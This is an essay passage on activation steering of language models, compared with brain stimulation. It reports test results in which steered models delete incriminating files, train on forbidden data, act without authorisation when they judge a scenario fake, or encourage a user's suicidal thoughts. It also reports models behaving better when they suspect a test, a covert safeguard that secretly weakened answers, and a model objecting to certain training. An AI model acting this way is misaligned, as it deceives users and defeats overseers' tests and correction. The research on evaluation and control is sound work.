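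Anthropic included steering in a safeguard for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. According to *Behold Mythos!*, if a request concerned building highly capable AI, the company could make the model less effective with altered prompts, steering vectors or a small amount of fine-tuning, without telling the user. After a strong negative reaction, Anthropic changed this within 48 hours, according to the forum post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a visible switch to a weaker model instead. It states that the original worry was speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards.

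The human evidence gives a practical reason to prefer the visible switch. A user who received a deliberately weakened answer could easily have taken it for an ordinary mistake, and asking the model might not have helped, because steered models, like stimulated patients, often attribute an induced effect to some other cause.

### Suppressing the signs of a test

Developers have found more use for steering in testing. Before releasing a model, they place it in invented situations that tempt it to misbehave, such as a job where it could delete evidence against itself. If the model recognises the test, it may behave well only for that reason. Developers therefore steer against this recognition, called evaluation awareness, and check whether the model behaves worse.

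Steering can change how often a model shows evaluation awareness. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested QwQ on 100 harmful requests. QwQ showed this awareness on 22.9% of them without steering, on none when the researchers steered it away from awareness, and on 54.7% when they steered it towards awareness.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how steering affected the model's behavior. The team chose ten features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and built four more vectors from pairs of contrasting statements. In one pair, the first statement said the model was being tested in a simulated conversation, and the second said it was talking with a user. The team then steered against each vector in turn.

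| Test | Unsteered model mentioned being tested | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered | Older model, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temptations to misbehave (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Sabotaging research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

In the first test, all the vectors made the model mention testing less often, but most raised misconduct to no more than 5%, or not at all. Ten random features of the same strength reduced these mentions less and produced no misconduct. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly to the steering, which suggests that later training had improved the model's conduct as well as its ability to recognise tests.

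In longer simulated conversations, the steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue harmful aims of its own. In one conversation, it trained a system on private user data marked "DO NOT USE", after writing that this would violate the policy. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, but that the model was still better behaved than its predecessor.

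The results for Mythos Preview in April 2026 were similar. Anthropic steered an early version against vectors for being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when watched. Misconduct rose moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, said much more often than earlier models that it was being tested, but that this awareness had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

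### What a steered test can show

These experiments are hard to interpret because steering can change more than the model's belief that it is in a test. Suppose an unsteered model misbehaves 1% of the time in a test, which is a log-odds of −4.6. If believing the situation was real would add 1 to the log-odds, the unsteered model would misbehave less than 3% of the time in a real situation. But if the steering vector also makes the model less careful, and this adds another 1.2, the steered model has log-odds of −2.4 and misbehaves 8% of the time. The test would then overstate the danger, or understate it if the side effect made the model more careful.

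Anthropic raises this problem itself, in a scenario where a compliance scan was about to uncover the model's misconduct. The unsteered model refused to delete the incriminating files and never mentioned a test. With one vector suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files without writing any reasoning about whether to. Suppressing the vector may have removed an unspoken suspicion that this was a test, or it may have just made the model reason less well. Worse reasoning would resemble the hasty choices of some patients with DBS. A developer who saw only the deleted files couldn't tell which had happened.

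Random vectors help rule out the possibility that any disturbance would cause misconduct, but ten is a small sample. If one in ten random directions caused misconduct, a sample of ten would include none of them about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Anthropic also matched the random features in size to the other features, but not to the vectors built from contrasting statements, which varied in size and included the one that led to the deleted files.

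Comparisons with random vectors also cannot show whether a particular vector combines evaluation awareness with something else. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that steering Llama 3.1 8B along a direction separating tests from real use changed its results on three tasks, while matched random vectors reproduced none of these effects. The steering also modestly lowered general accuracy. The changes on the three tasks therefore depended on the particular direction, but steering along it affected more than evaluation awareness.

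Another difficulty is that a model may stop mentioning the test while still detecting it. Similarly, some participants in Grassi and colleagues' choice-blindness experiment noticed that the photographs had been swapped but said nothing.

Awareness that a situation is fake does not always improve a model's behaviour either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes using a tool that translates activations into text, without steering. In some transcripts already flagged by Anthropic's monitoring, the translations described the situation as fake and as an opening for unauthorised action, and the model took that action. Such translations can be wrong, but reading activations does not disturb the behaviour under study.

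*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that steering Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B towards awareness of being tested lowered its self-preservation score from 56.7% to 39.9%, while steering against it barely changed the score. Without steering, the model used words suggesting awareness only 0.8% of the time, so there was probably little to suppress. The drop fits the idea that models behave better when they suspect a test, though the vector's side effects could also explain it.

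Developers could estimate those side effects by applying the same vector where the model already shows little evaluation awareness. Anthropic found signs of such awareness in only about 0.3% of roughly 2,700 replies from real coding sessions with Mythos Preview. If the vector also made the model careless on copies of those sessions, the cause would have to be something other than reduced awareness. The financial-crimes test is similar to this check, because Sonnet 4.5 seldom mentioned testing there. Steering produced no misconduct in that test, which is mildly reassuring, but the model may have been too averse to financial crime for a small change to affect its behavior.

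### Keeping an assistant in character

Developers can also use steering to control a model's personality. A persona vector represents a trait such as flattery or a tendency to invent facts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training models, explains that researchers can produce this vector automatically from a written description of the trait. The vector is again the difference between average activations for answers that show the trait and answers that don't, taken at the layer where steering has the strongest effect. Developers can use it to monitor or suppress the trait.

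Developers can also use steering to keep a model from learning an unwanted trait, by adding a vector for that trait during training. Suppose the training examples contain useful medical advice in a flattering tone, and matching this tone requires the model's activations to move 3 units towards flattery. Ordinary training would change the weights to produce that shift. If the developers add the 3 units themselves, the model can match the examples without learning to flatter. When they remove the vector after training, the flattery should disappear.

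This preventative steering resembles long-term DBS more closely than ordinary steering does, because the model's weights adapt while the vector is present. Patients with depression may relapse when doctors withdraw the current, and developers using preventative steering expect the model's behavior to change when they remove the vector. They should therefore test the model after removing it, in case training overcompensated or the vector also represented something useful. For example, if the flattery vector also represented warmth, the model might not learn warmth from the examples either.

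Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that represents a chatbot's usual helpful character. They had three models play 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost, then took the average activations for the models' default behaviour and subtracted the average for fully adopted roles. The models tended to drift away from the assistant end of this axis when a simulated user confided emotional distress or pressed them about their own consciousness. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts.

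To prevent this, the team used activation capping, which intervenes only if the model has drifted too far:

h′ = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis scaled to length 1, h·v is the position of the activation h along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Capping changes an activation only when its position is below τ, much as a closed-loop implant acts only when needed. For example, if v is (1, 0, 0) and τ is 2, capping changes (0.5, 1, 3) to (2, 1, 3) but leaves (3, 1, 3) unchanged.

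Lu and colleagues capped activations in 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. This cut harmful responses to prompts that used a false persona by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. When the team replayed the distressing conversation with capping, Llama identified the user's suicidal thoughts as a sign of serious distress.

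This is one of the most promising results for steering as a lasting control, but the team chose the settings partly because they did well on these same tests. Raj found that settings chosen this way often lose more accuracy on new questions. The team did not test frontier or reasoning models, and simulated users may not behave like distressed people. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds set in English do not transfer to other languages. If a model's normal activations in another language lie below the English threshold, capping would alter ordinary answers.

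### Recovery in the middle of an answer

Steering is less useful for control if the model can undo it. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* measured how often this happens by asking five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards something irrelevant. In one trial, Llama 3.3 70B had to explain how to calculate probability while a feature for body positions was turned up. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation, although it still included an irrelevant law of optics.

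Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, recovered less than 1% of the time. No model restarted in any of the 7,892 unsteered answers. The count includes only recoveries that the model announced, so unannounced ones may have been more common.

The result only weakly supports the prediction that steering will fail as models improve. One large model can't establish that resistance grows with size, and the team says it can't separate the effect of size from that of architecture or training. It also steered Llama 3.3 70B about 41% of the way through the network, earlier than in the other models, which left a larger share of the layers in which to recover. The paper does cite earlier work in which steering became less effective in larger Llama 2 models.

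Reading off-topic text can be enough to make the model correct itself, even with no steering vector to detect. When the researchers gave an unsteered copy the off-topic beginning of a steered answer, it corrected itself 7% to 13.5% of the time. The steered model did so only 2% to 3% of the time in the matched test, so steering made corrections less likely. About 95% of the unsteered corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered ones. Electrical stimulation may have disrupted a similar self-check in the premotor patients who said "OK" while their hand stayed still.

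It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. Under continued steering, answers scored 8.7 for relevance with no helpful text before them, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage of the same length, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Recent on-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction or from some internal resistance to steering. Switching off 26 features linked to self-correction reduced restarts by a quarter, so those features probably contribute to restarts.

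Instructions matter more than any of this. Telling Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it went off topic raised restarts from 7.4% to 31.7% and successful recoveries to 14.8%. The ability to recover could help a model withstand tampering with its activations, but it could also help it undo a safety measure. The researchers did not test steering used as a safety measure. A vector that suppresses evaluation awareness doesn't pull a model off topic, such as by making it write about body positions in an answer on probability, so there may be no obvious mistake to trigger a correction.

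### What the human record recommends

Brain stimulation studies offer several lessons for steering models, although applying them this way is an inference. The best supported is that a subject's own account of what the intervention did is unreliable. Patients have attributed amusement caused by stimulation to the people around them, and have believed they were moving when they were not. A steered model's report can suggest what to investigate, but evidence of what the steering did has to come from the model's behaviour and from measurements of its activations.

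Sham trials are as useful with models as with patients, because both sometimes report an effect that isn't there. If researchers ask a model whether it notices steering, they should also ask when they have added no vector. Random vectors can show whether any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect. Researchers should add them at the same layers and at the same size as the real vector, and use far more than ten if a rare effect would matter.

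The tests also need to cover more than the behaviour the developer wants to change. Measuring only a patient's tremor would not reveal hasty decisions, and similarly, a calmer model may blackmail less but delete files more readily. Developers could sensibly start by testing decisions, honesty, refusals and mathematics in every language the model will use. An independent tester who talks to the model without knowing its settings might also notice something the developer's tests missed, just as a patient's family sometimes notices what a doctor's tests miss.

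Developers should also start with weak steering and raise the strength in steps, as surgeons do with current, recording the results at each step because an effect can reverse as strength increases. Anthropic tuned the strengths for Sonnet 4.5 by trial and error to get the largest effect without badly damaging the model's answers, and said it needed more systematic methods. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a strength of a tenth of a typical activation, about the highest that caused no more than a negligible number of odd outputs. A low limit like this is safer, but testing a range of strengths would have shown whether misconduct rose steadily with strength.

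Surgeons usually stimulate a site to learn what it does before they remove tissue or leave an electrode there for years. Steering, too, is most useful at first for learning what a feature does. If suppressing a feature leads to misconduct, developers can look for the training examples that shaped the feature or write more realistic tests. They need stronger evidence before keeping a steering vector in a released model, ideally from a comparison with a good prompt on new tasks. The BROADEN trial shows the risk of relying on promising results from studies without a control group.

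### The case that steering is different

A defender of steering could reply that most of these precautions address problems specific to brains, because developers know exactly what they added, can rerun a conversation without it and can try dangerous settings on a copy of the model. Steering may also do less damage than the alternatives. Goedecke reports a programmer's point that changing a model's weights to remove refusals can harm the model more than steering, which a developer can apply only when needed.

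This is a good argument when developers can measure the outcome they care about. If capping activations reduces harmful answers on thousands of new conversations and nothing else gets worse, it hardly matters whether anyone understands every step in between. Doctors used DBS for tremor on much the same basis.

This argument is much weaker for tests of evaluation awareness, where developers want to know what the unsteered model would do in a real situation. Running more trials measures the steered model more precisely, but it can't answer that question unless the vector changes only the model's belief about being tested. Developers therefore need other evidence, such as the unsteered model's behaviour in real use or in tests too realistic for it to recognise.

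### Consent and welfare

If models had experiences, steering one towards despair to see what it does could be cruel. Anthropic says it is deeply uncertain whether Claude has morally relevant experiences, but thinks confidently denying this would be a mistake. Anthropic also argues that states resembling distress can lead to misbehaviour, which is a reason to study them whether or not the model feels anything.

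In interviews, Mythos 5.1 said it would object to having its values covertly steered, but it accepted monitoring, adversarial testing and changes through continued training. Its objection therefore seems to be partly to secrecy, and developers could easily respect it by disclosing what kinds of steering they use. However, training shaped the model's answer, so the answer is weak evidence of a real interest. The model often noted that it might answer positively only because of its training, and it said it would not consent to training that shapes such reports.

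Asking a model while it is steered would be no better, because its answer would be hard to interpret, as patients' approval is under stimulation. An unsteered model could answer in advance, as patients do before surgery, but its developers would already have influenced whatever values any earlier version had. A modest precaution would be to avoid strong unpleasant steering when a weaker vector would be enough to answer the research question, and to end such experiments early. Researchers could also give a model a tool for cancelling the steering, like Berg and Kaiser's, and let it stop an experiment without first settling whether it has anything to escape from.
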